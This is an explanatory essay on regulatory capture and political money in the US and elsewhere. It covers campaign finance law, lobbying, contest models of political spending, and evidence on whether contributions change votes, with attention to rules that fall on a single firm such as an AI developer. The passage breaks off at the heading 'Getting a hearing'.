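# How money shapes the rules on one powerful person or firm: campaign finance, lobbying, public persuasion and AI developers

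## What regulatory capture is, and the legal forms of political money

Regulatory capture occurs when an interested party's efforts shift a rule, or the way officials enforce it, towards that party and away from the public interest. Scholars developed the idea to explain why agencies created to restrain railways, airlines and broadcasters so often seemed to protect them. In most of that work the interested party is an industry, but it can also be one person or firm. A law, tax, permit or decision is a single-actor rule if most of its costs or benefits fall on one person or firm, whether or not the text names them. Examples include a tax that one billionaire would mostly pay, a subsidy for one company's power stations, and a safety law whose costs fall on one developer of advanced AI.

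People and firms subject to regulation have an obvious motive to spend money on politics. People who use the term "capture" loosely tend to conflate two separate questions, whether the money changes anything and whether the public loses when it does.

### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He put the cost to Americans of quotas on imported oil at $5 billion or more a year, but it was spread so thinly that hardly anyone had reason to learn about it, let alone organise against it, while the oil industry had strong reason to defend the quotas. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through contributions, fund-raising, campaign workers and programmes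 to "educate (or uneducate)" the people affected. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect them to try to elect a more cooperative successor.

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long, since trucks competed poorly over distance, and where the roads were good. These findings fit the theory, though the one about roads also fits a public interest in protecting bad roads from damage. His figures on occupational licensing were weaker, and he wrote that they were not robust.

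Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's 1971 article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Later economists applied the phrase to his theory and described how capture works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of the revolving door between agencies and industry, of lobbying as a supply of information, and of coercive pressure on officials. Drawing on that review, Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, describe capture as influence so excessive that regulators act primarily for the industry they regulate. They count legislators as regulators too, since agencies work from statutes. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* takes from Dal Bó a broad definition of regulation that covers every form of state intervention in the economy, including taxes and subsidies.

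"Excessive" is a subjective standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits is not enough, because every regulation redistributes income and so has winners. Carpenter and Moss also require that policy be bent consistently or repeatedly, which suits an agency with a long record. A single-actor rule may involve only one statute or one vote, so a claim of capture there has to rely more on evidence of intent and cause.

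Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, the regulation does less good than it should but still leaves the public better off than having none. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Stigler worried mostly about industries that obtained rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think more recent allegations tend to concern what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One way to do this is through preemption, in which the federal government overrides state rules on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised.

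None of this requires bribery, the crime of directly exchanging an official act for money. Justice Elena Kagan describes a clear example of bribery in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). President Nixon's administration had decided against raising milk subsidies. After meeting industry leaders, Nixon had aides tell the dairymen that he would announce an increase only if they reaffirmed a $2 million campaign pledge. Most political money involves no such bargain. Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, separates illegal exchanges from cronyism (favours for friends and associates) and from lawful contributions and lobbying, which may or may not lead to either.

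Ordinary representation is harder to distinguish from capture. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, asks why Iowans tend to end up on the agriculture committees of Congress. A senator from Iowa who votes for farm subsidies may be costing the rest of the country money, but if she does it because her voters farm, her vote isn't the result of industry influence. Persuasion is also hard to separate from capture. Some scholars speak of "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think as the industry thinks. Engstrom objects that this begins to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose. Carpenter and Moss would count a shift in opinion as capture only if it harmed the public and firms had deliberately caused it for private gain.

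### The no-money test

Engstrom observes that every claim of capture rests on a difficult counterfactual about what regulation in the public interest would have looked like. Political money passes the test for capture only if it changed the rule and the public would have been better off with the rule that would have existed without it. Three hard examples show how this test works.

Suppose a senator has opposed wealth taxes for twenty years, and a billionaire who would pay one gives to her campaign. She would have voted the same way without the gift, so her vote is not evidence of capture. But the test applies to the rule, which also depends on who holds the seat and how much effort that person makes. The money may have won her a close race against someone who favoured the tax, or led her to spend a month killing the bill in committee when she would otherwise have just voted no. In either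 case the money may have changed the outcome, and whether that amounts to capture then depends on the merits of the tax.

Suppose an agency proposes an expensive safety test, and the one firm that must run it sends a lobbyist with sound measurements showing that a cheaper test catches the same faults. If the agency then changes the rule, money made the difference and the firm gained, but the public lost nothing, so this is not capture. In the formal model of *Regulatory capture and quality*, being able to influence an official can even give an industry a reason to produce more information, so making officials immune to influence is not generally best. But if the lobbyist reports the costs accurately and leaves out the accidents, and nobody else can afford to supply the accident figures, the official may make a worse decision than if she had known neither.

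The last example is an accurate advertisement. Voters are about to approve a ballot measure, a law they decide on directly, that would bind one company. The company advertises, correctly, that the measure will cost each household $300 a year, and a majority turns against it. Without the money, the measure would have passed. Yet the voters have learned something relevant, and it would be odd to call the choice they would have made in ignorance a better guide to the public interest. That judgment is less certain if the company's claim airs forty times as often as an equally true reply. In that case, it is probably fairer to compare the result with how they would have voted after hearing both.

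All these verdicts depend on some measure of the public interest, and scholars have not agreed on one. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. In ProMarket, the University of Chicago's online magazine on business and politics, Carpenter has suggested using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency drifts from its statute, but helps little when money shaped the statute itself, which will often be the worry with a single-actor rule. The usable evidence in those cases is rougher and consists of opinion polls from before the campaign, independent estimates of costs and harms, and votes on comparable questions. Complaints from the losing side deserve less weight. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41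 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that participants who failed to get their way were more likely to call the process captured.

### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking single-actor rules especially exposed runs as follows.

1. A single actor has unusually strong reasons to spend money on the rule.
2. Spending changes what legislators or voters do.
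3. The change departs from what the public would otherwise have chosen.

If all three are true, such rules are prone to capture, though many single-actor rules may still be uncaptured. "Would otherwise have chosen" has to mean chosen with at least as good a grasp of the facts, or the accurate advertisement would count as capture.

If Premise 1 is right, spending should rise as one actor holds more of what is at stake. Stigler conjectured something similar about industries: the more concentrated they are, the more they can invest in legislation, because fewer firms can leave the spending to others. Cases where the stakes are large but spending is small would count against the premise, and they are common. Igan and Lambert note that Citigroup spent $5.47 million on lobbying in 2016, while reporting revenue of $17 billion for the last quarter of that year alone. Low spending could mean that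 influence is cheap or that it is hardly worth buying. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms spend in proportion to what they could gain.

A link between money and votes is weak evidence for premise 2, because donors favour politicians who already agree with them, so the two would be correlated even if no gift ever changed a mind. Milyo illustrates this with the presidential election of 2000, when companies could still make unlimited "soft money" gifts to parties. The economist Brian Knight found that companies which gave more also saw larger stock-market gains as the contest moved their way. Had the gifts caused the gains, they would have returned about 2,000 percent, and investors would hardly have passed up such returns. More likely, the companies that gave were the ones with the most at stake in the result. Better evidence comes from settings where money varies for reasons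 unrelated to a politician's views, such as randomised experiments and close elections. Close-election studies compare donors to narrow winners with donors to narrow losers, as if chance had decided who won. If large studies of these kinds found no difference, premise 2 would be in doubt, at least for the behaviour they measured. Recorded votes are a crude measure because they do not show what happens when a committee rewrites a bill.

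Premise 3 gains support when a rule moves against settled public opinion or independent estimates of its effects, and documents show who pushed for it. It loses support when the spender gets something that disinterested analysts had already recommended. Engstrom finds little solid evidence of classic, money-driven capture, and notes that diffuse interests often do well while concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. But he suspects that scholars have looked for capture in the wrong place. Agencies write general rules in public, after notice and comment. They settle individual disputes and decide whether to bring enforcement actions with far less scrutiny, and those decisions often concern one firm.

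### The legal forms of political money

Much of American campaign finance law rests on a narrower concept than capture. The Supreme Court accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it.

A campaign contribution is money a donor gives to a candidate's own campaign. Congress capped contributions in 1974, after Watergate, and the Supreme Court upheld the caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because a donor can give a large sum in exchange for a political favor. An individual may now give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A company may not give to a federal candidate from its own funds, but it can sponsor a political action committee, or PAC, which collects money from employees and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

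*Buckley* also struck down caps on independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. The Court wrote that the idea of government restricting some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) extended this reasoning to company spending on ballot measures. Massachusetts had barred companies from spending on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business, and several wanted to oppose a graduated income tax. The Court ruled for the companies, five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a vote on a ballot measure has no candidate to corrupt and that the value of speech to voters does not depend on who pays for it. A ballot committee, the body that raises and spends money on a measure, can therefore take unlimited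 sums from a single company, though states generally require it to report its donors.

Two decisions in 2010 did the same for elections to office. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court let companies and unions pay for independent expenditures from their own treasuries, on the ground that such spending does not corrupt. In *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court extended that reasoning to contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures. The result was the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but must name its donors.

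Donors who prefer not to be named can give to a 501(c)(4) group, a non-profit named after a section of the tax code. These groups may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as election work is not their primary activity, and they usually do not have to disclose their donors. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the group's name. Bribes can also be paid through these groups, as in the FirstEnergy case in Ohio, where a utility's payments to the speaker of the state House went through a 501(c)(4).

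Lobbying, which is paid contact with officials to influence a law, rule or decision, has no spending cap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires federal lobbyists to report what a client pays them, the issues they work on and the bodies they approach. According to Igan and Lambert, the financial sector reported spending $7.4 billion on lobbying from 1998 to 2016 and put $4.6 billion into elections. The true lobbying figure is probably higher, because people who spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying can avoid registering. One estimate that Igan and Lambert cite puts unregistered lobbying at about the same size as registered lobbying.

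The latest change came on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *NRSC v. FEC* to strike down federal limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. Those limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and reached at most $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate. The majority held that contribution limits, disclosure and the ban on earmarking (routing a gift through the party to a chosen candidate) were enough to stop donors from evading the contribution caps. Kagan replied that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills. A joint fundraising committee makes this practical, since it can collect $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party in one appeal. The law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election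 Commission* (2026) explains that the limits on gifts from individuals and corporate PACs survive, and that companies may still fund outside groups.

The Court's reasoning may matter more to a billionaire or a large company than the new route through the parties, since super PACs already offered an uncapped route. The majority restated that influence, access and gratitude are not corruption, and that Congress may not limit spending to reduce them. If a donor used gratitude to bend a rule, the result could fully meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but preventing it would still not justify a spending limit. Reform proposals, and the lawsuits over them, have to deal with this difference between capture and what the Court counts as corruption.

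Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), upholding a law that capped election advertising by anyone other than a party or candidate. The cap was C$150,000 nationally, with no more than C$3,000 of that in any one district, and both figures have since risen with inflation. The majority accepted the aim that *Buckley* had ruled out, keeping the wealthy from dominating the debate so that voters could hear other voices. A Canadian company that dislikes a law can still hire lobbyists, but it cannot lawfully spend C$100 million on election advertising during a federal campaign.

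## Why a rule that falls on one person or firm is different

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest usually won't organise to defend it. Many political theorists before the 1960s had assumed they would. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes Olson's central claim that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", unless the group is quite small or some special device makes them. The reason is free riding. Everyone in the group enjoys the result whether or not they contributed, so each member would rather leave the contributing to others.

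Suppose a proposed rule would cost 100 firms $2 million each. A $1 million campaign that cut the rule's chances by two percentage points would be worth $4 million to the firms together but only $40,000 to each, so no firm will pay for it alone. If a single firm bore the whole $200 million, the campaign would be worth $4 million to that firm, and it wouldn't need others to contribute. Suppose the rule would also benefit 20 million households by $10 each. The campaign would cost each household an expected 20 cents, which is less than the postage on a letter objecting to it.

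Political scientists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, because the classic cases are favours such as import quotas. The pattern also holds when one firm bears the costs and the public gets the benefits.

Groups do find ways round the problem. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) identified 559 energy firms and associations in the federal lobbying reports for 2007 and 2008. The top tenth accounted for 76 percent of the $608 million spent, which fits Olson's logic, although big firms spend more on most things. But eight of those 55 top spenders were trade associations, such as the American Petroleum Institute, so companies evidently do pool their money. A single firm may therefore have only a modest advantage over an organised industry, though its advantage over 20 million households is very large.

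### What a government would charge

Olson's argument is about who will organise. What a government does when an organised interest turns up with money is a separate matter, and the standard model of it comes from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in its final form in 1994. Each lobby offers the government contributions that depend on how much tariff protection it gets. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

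G = aW + C

where C is total contributions and W is the welfare of the whole population, including the profits of the lobbying firms. The weight a is the number of contribution dollars that would make up, in the government's eyes, for one dollar of lost welfare. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, explain it as a price. If a is 1, a lobby must pay as much as the damage its tariff does. If a is 10, it must pay ten times the damage.

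Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, used American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983 to estimate the weights at about 0.98 for welfare and 0.02 for contributions, so a is roughly 49. They found this surprising, but even such a high weight on welfare doesn't stop a government from selling policies that simply move money from households to a firm. W includes the firm's own gain, so these policies barely change it. For example, an exemption might be worth $200 million to one company and cost everyone else $203 million. Welfare falls by $3 million, so the government wants at least 49 times that, or $147 million, which the company could profitably pay. If the exemption cost everyone else $210 million, the price would be $490 million and there would be no deal. On these numbers, a government that cares a great deal about total welfare will still sell transfers that waste little.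 It will refuse to sell an exemption from a safety rule if it knows that the rule prevents serious accidents.

Across the 54 countries that Gawande and colleagues studied, estimates of a ranged from 0.06 in Nepal and 0.16 in Bangladesh to more than 50 in Hong Kong and Singapore. The ranking roughly matched Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. Gawande and colleagues inferred a from which industries got tariffs, without looking at what anyone paid, so a low value of a is evidence of favouritism but only indirect evidence of money's influence.

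In Grossman and Helpman's model, if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the lobbies' demands cancel out and the result is free trade. Policy is distorted when some people have no lobby, and with a single-actor rule that may be nearly everyone else. The model treats each industry as one actor, which assumes that its firms have already overcome Olson's collective action problem. Bombardini later rebuilt the model so that individual firms decide whether to lobby. The original simplification doesn't matter for a rule on a single firm, because the firm is the lobby.

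### A contest between two spenders

Someone who pays a government's price is guaranteed the result, but in most political fights the result is uncertain and somebody may be spending on the other side. Economists often model such fights with a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Say that side 1 spends x₁, side 2 spends x₂, and winning is worth V₁ to the first and V₂ to the second. Side 1's expected profit is V₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. It goes on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. For side 2 the condition is V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Dividing one by the other gives x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting back,

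x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and side 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, give the solution for any number of contestants. For a firm with $200 million at stake, the two-sided version works out as follows.

| Opponent's stake | Firm spends | Opponent spends | Firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
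| $10m | $9.1m | $0.5m | 95% |
| $100m | $44.4m | $22.2m | 67% |
| $150m | $49.0m | $36.7m | 57% |

The top row could represent a public interest group. Its $10 million is the stake it can mobilise, and the rule might be worth far more than that to the public as a whole. In this model, if each member decides independently how much to spend, the group spends only what its most interested member would spend alone. The bottom row could represent a rival company that would gain from the rule.

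The table is a little awkward for premise 1. The firm has the same $200 million at stake in every row, yet it spends five times as much against the rival as against the public group, and wins far less often. The formula also implies that the side with more at stake never spends more than its opponent's stake. A firm with $20 billion at stake would still spend just under $10 million to beat the group in the top row. If firms spent in proportion to their stakes, small spending alongside large stakes would count against premise 1, but it may only mean that the firm has no serious opponent. That is unlikely to be the whole reason American political spending is so small. Still, premise 1 is safer as a claim that a lone actor has strong reasons to spend whatever winning takes, which may not be much.

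A lopsided contest also discourages the weaker side. Nti, in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, showed that when the favourite's stake rises, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less. If the firm's stake doubles to $400 million, the public group cuts its spending from about $450,000 to $240,000. With more than two contestants, the weaker ones may stay out entirely. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, credit this result to Arye Hillman and John Riley, who used it to explain why so few players lobby actively. By Díaz-García and colleagues' formula, a contestant stays out if its stake is smaller than the others' combined spending. The two firms in the bottom row would spend $85.7 million, so a public group with a $10 million stake to mobilise, and with aims that differ from both firms', would spend nothing. When two companies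 fight each other, as rival AI donors now do in American elections, the public may go unrepresented.

### Where the contest model fails

Those numbers depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows what the other has at stake, both spend once and at the same time, neither runs out of money, and a dollar from either side is equally persuasive. One side wins the whole prize, and the officials have no opinions of their own.

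Some of these matter less than one might expect. If the bigger spender wins for certain, as in an auction where the losers also pay, the pattern is the same but a little starker. Mealem and Nitzan show in *Contest effort* that the favourite then spends, on average, half of its opponent's stake. Against the public group, the firm would spend about $5 million and win 97.5 percent of the time. Against the rival, it would spend $75 million and win about 62 percent of the time.

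Assuming that officials have no opinions is a much more serious problem. In the simple contest, a firm that spends one dollar against an opponent who spends nothing is certain to win, which isn't true in Congress. Kang studied 538 energy policies in the Congress of 2007–2008, of which 45 became law, and estimated that an unopposed lobby would have to spend $3 million or more to shift a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points. Most of what decides whether a policy passes was in place before the lobbying began. Yet Kang put the average stake at over $500 million, and 1.2 percent of that is $6 million, so lobbying still earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent. Companies don't report what they spend on each policy, so these figures rest on a model of how they divide their budgets. If the figures are even roughly right, they support premise 1 but weaken premise 2, because a firm can have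 an excellent reason to spend money that hardly ever changes the outcome.

Lobbying money is also more effective for some firms than for others. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, a 2009 plan to cap American carbon emissions that passed the House and failed in the Senate, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated which firms stood to gain or lose from the bill and compared their lobbying. Firms that expected to lose were more effective at lowering the bill's chances than expected winners were at raising them, according to emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lobbying on both sides together cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. If this holds more widely, a firm trying to block a new rule has an advantage over one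 asking for a new favour, which the simple contest leaves out.

The government may also take part in the contest. Langtry (2022), in *Inside the West Wing*, models a government with limited political capital and many fights to win. It gives some interest groups what they want in exchange for resources, which it then uses against the others. Langtry's example is the Obama administration's health reform, in which the administration dropped provisions that would have allowed cheaper medicines to be re-imported. In return, the drug industry agreed to provide $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage, and its trade association was willing to spend $150 million on advertisements for the bill. Leaked emails show officials and lobbyists agreeing on their content and placement.

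In this model, a government that cannot win every fight concedes the ones where losing does the least harm. An exemption for one company is an obvious candidate, because it is valuable to the company and does little harm to everyone else. Such a deal involves little visible lobbying, so low spending on a rule that applies to one firm could mean either that the firm gave up or that it had already got what it wanted.

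### The cost of being visible

Although a large stake helps the firm, a rule with one target is also easier for its supporters to explain to the public. "Make this billionaire pay" fits on a placard more easily than a change to depreciation schedules does, and a legislator who sides with the target can expect an opponent to bring it up.

The best-known account of when this matters is Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters never think about takeover rules. Politicians gain little by mastering them, so they tend to defer to the managers who have. Culpepper concludes in the final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that the more the public cares about an issue, the less managers can exercise disproportionate influence over its rules. Culpepper contrasts takeovers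 with executive pay, which voters do get angry about. The book attributes managers' influence to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and explicitly not to campaign donations. This supports the idea that business often gets its way, but casts doubt on the assumption that it does so through contributions.

Evidence from the United States points the same way. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes Mark Smith's study of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Issues that unite all of business are usually prominent, so politicians can win votes by resisting business. One company seeking one clause may not face the same resistance, because the clause may never make the news. A cross-country comparison by Gawande and colleagues offers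 some support too. It found that governments put more weight on public welfare where more of the population was informed, and less where advertising was more effective at swaying voters. Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In this contest, visibility can make the firm spend more and win less often. Suppose a scandal raises the stake that the public group can mobilise from $10 million to $100 million. The firm's spending rises from $9.1 million to $44.4 million, and its chance of winning falls from 95 to 67 percent. Hostility could also make the firm's money less persuasive. If it had to spend four dollars to match each dollar from the group with the original $10 million stake, it would spend about $28 million and win 83 percent of the time. A huge, well-publicised campaign by one company is therefore poor evidence of capture by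 itself, and may be a sign that the company is in trouble. Quiet cases deserve at least as much suspicion and are much harder for researchers to find.

Critics of Culpepper question whether salience, meaning how much voters notice and care about an issue, is an inherent property of a policy area. A 2021 special issue of the journal *Politics & Society*, which FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) summarises, argued that it is not. Campaigners can draw public attention to a dull subject, and companies can try to keep it dull or change what the argument is about. Companies may even prefer public attention, because a firm that would lose a technical argument with an expert regulator might do better by rallying its customers. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper conceded that the business world had changed in the decade since his book, but maintained that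 quiet politics was alive and well.

This criticism weakens any forecast that starts from a rule's subject. If people partly create an issue's salience, a company concerned with one rule has as much reason to spend on controlling attention as on winning the argument, and Olson's logic applies to that spending too.

### General laws that fall on one firm

Legislatures are supposed to write rules for everyone and leave individual cases to courts and agencies. Justice Robert Jackson gave a practical reason in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). Officials who must apply a rule generally will face the anger of everyone it burdens, whereas officials who can pick out a few people escape that backlash. In Olson's terms, people under a general burden have others who share their interest in opposing it. The same applies to favours, since a tax break that every firm can claim costs the treasury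 enough for people to notice.

The US Constitution enforces only a small part of this ideal. It forbids Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or an identifiable group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court used the ban to strike down a law that stopped the pay of three named federal employees whom a congressional committee had accused of subversion. A law that singles someone out violates the ban only if it also punishes them. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that named former president Richard Nixon and took control of his papers, because Congress had a legitimate purpose other than punishing him and he was a reasonable "class of one". A federal appeals court likewise rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024, although the law named the company.

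Companies occasionally win bill of attainder challenges. After a long outage at a nuclear plant, New York passed a law to stop Consolidated Edison, the plant's owner, from charging customers for the resulting costs. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the law was a bill of attainder. The ban on such bills does not apply to favours, so Congress may give one company a subsidy or an exemption. Many state constitutions go further and forbid special laws where a general law would do. This restriction spread in the nineteenth century after legislatures had granted charters and privileges to individual companies.

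Drafters can get round even that by describing the target instead of naming it. The federal Tax Reform Act of 1986 contained a provision for a corporation incorporated on 13 June 1917 with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. Only Phillips Petroleum fitted that description, and few voters reading the act would have known it.

A threshold can also place a burden on a single firm, and do so more respectably. In 2006 Maryland required private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend a set share of payroll on health care or pay the difference to the state. For-profit companies had to spend 8 percent. Four employers were large enough to be covered, but only Walmart was left with a burden. Johns Hopkins University, as a non-profit, had a lower target that it already met. The supermarket chain Giant Food already spent more than 8 percent, and lobbied for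 the bill. An amendment effectively exempted the defence company Northrop Grumman.

There are good reasons to write thresholds, since small firms may be unable to bear the cost of a rule and the largest may do most of the harm. But a threshold can also change firms' reasons to fight or support a rule, as it did in Maryland. Each employer that dropped out left Walmart with a stronger reason to fight and one fewer ally, while Giant Food had a commercial reason to back a rule that would raise a competitor's costs. Walmart still had the support of its trade association, the Retail Industry Leaders Association, which sued. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that federal law on employee benefits preempted the Maryland act.

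## What campaign contributions buy

Legislators often vote the way their donors would like, and there are three main explanations. The first is exchange, in which a contribution, or the hope of another one, changes what the legislator does. The second is access, in which the contribution gets the donor a hearing, which may or may not persuade the legislator. The third is selection, in which donors give to legislators who already agree with them, so the contribution doesn't change the legislator. More than one explanation can apply in the same case, but they predict different things.

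| | Exchange | Access | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor gives a legislator more than before | Votes move towards the donor | Meetings increase, and votes move only if the donor is persuasive | Nothing changes |
| A legislator leaves the committee that oversees the donor | The donor gives less | The donor gives less | The donor keeps giving |
| The donor's candidate narrowly wins | The donor gains | The donor gains if a hearing is worth something | The donor gains, because an ally holds office |

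All three predict a gain when the donor's candidate wins. This limits what comparisons of close elections can show, because a company whose candidate narrowly wins may gain from a favour it bought or simply from having a sympathetic politician in office.

Shared views can't fully explain why companies give to legislators. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cite Grimmer and Powell's finding that when legislators lose a committee seat, companies the committee regulates tend to cut their contributions. The legislators' opinions have presumably stayed the same. Companies also give to both parties. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, notes that Goldman Sachs's PAC gave about equally to Democrats and Republicans in the 1998 election cycle. One of the bank's two chief executives, Jon Corzine, gave only to Democrats,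 and the other, Hank Paulson, gave almost entirely to Republicans. The two men were apparently supporting their own parties, while the bank had another reason to give.

### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 Gordon Tullock, the economist who developed the contest model, asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation affected hundreds of billions. If contributions bought policy at that price, they would be among the best investments in the country, and companies should have kept giving until the returns fell to ordinary levels.

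Thirty years later, *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that contributions were still small relative to the government spending at stake. Campaigns in 2000 cost $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in a year when the government bought $134 billion of defence goods and services. The sugar industry is the most extreme case. It won a 1985 vote on its subsidy by 267 to 146, and an earlier study by Stratmann estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without its contributions. Taken literally, the estimate implies that $192,000 in contributions protected more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar given.

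Companies could legally have given much more than they did. Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum, then $10,000 over a two-year cycle, and the average was $1,700. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most contributions are more like charitable gifts than investments. People give because they care about the result, a friend asked them, or they can afford it. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, at an average of roughly $115 each, which is too little to expect a subsidy in return. Even 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns overall. Company PACs behave more like investors, but a company's gift gives it little leverage because politicians can raise most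 of what they need from individuals.

This explains the total well, but it is less convincing for a company facing a rule of its own. In some economic models, a lone donor gets large favours for small contributions because politicians compete for its money. Ansolabehere and colleagues call these models unrealistic, since such returns would attract other donors. But when a rule applies to only one company, there may be no other donors to attract, because nobody else will bid for an exemption that only that company can use. Companies seeking other favours do compete for the same legislators' time, but much less directly.

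### Recorded votes

Ansolabehere and colleagues also surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or pointed the wrong way. In the other quarter, the effect was significant in the predicted direction, compared with the one test in 40 or so expected if contributions and votes were unrelated. The two are therefore associated, and the issue is whether selection explains the association.

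One study used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave members of the House between 1978 and 1994, based on 12 to 20 bills in each Congress. On a scale of 0 to 100, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score about two points higher, after allowing for the member's party and the politics of the district. A change of party was associated with a difference of more than 30 points. When the study compared the same member's scores in years with more and less corporate money, the two-point difference fell to about a tenth of a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores from five other organisations, including unions and environmental groups, gave similar results.

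We would expect this if donors give to members who already agree with them. But the Chamber scores members on issues that matter to business in general, so a clause that matters to one company would barely affect their scores.

The same method gives a different answer for sugar, a narrower interest. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied votes in 2013 and 2018 on two amendments aimed at sugar subsidies. They found strong evidence that when the industry's contributions to a member changed, so did the member's likelihood of voting with the industry. *A comment on Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting* (He and Petrovičová, 2023) reran the analysis with different statistical methods and largely confirmed the result. Comparing members with themselves accounts for any fixed sympathy for sugar growers, but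 not for sympathy that developed between the votes. For example, a member who came to depend on farm votes after 2013 might have attracted more sugar money by 2018, but would have voted for sugar without it.

Matter, Roberti and a co-author looked for signs of vote-buying in the margins by which bills pass. Someone paying for votes has no reason to buy more than the bill needs, so bills passed with bought votes should cluster just above the number needed to pass. In two decades of House votes, they found a link between narrow passage and well-timed contributions. But party leaders also avoid holding votes they expect to lose narrowly, which would create a similar cluster without any money, so the case for vote-buying depends heavily on the timing of the contributions.

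Studying members one at a time can also miss the influence of money. *Either with Us or Against Us* points out that Democrats and Republicans now vote as blocs and raise money largely to win majorities. If a company's money influences what the party decides, members who received it and members who didn't will vote the same way, so comparing them will show no effect.

### Getting a hearing

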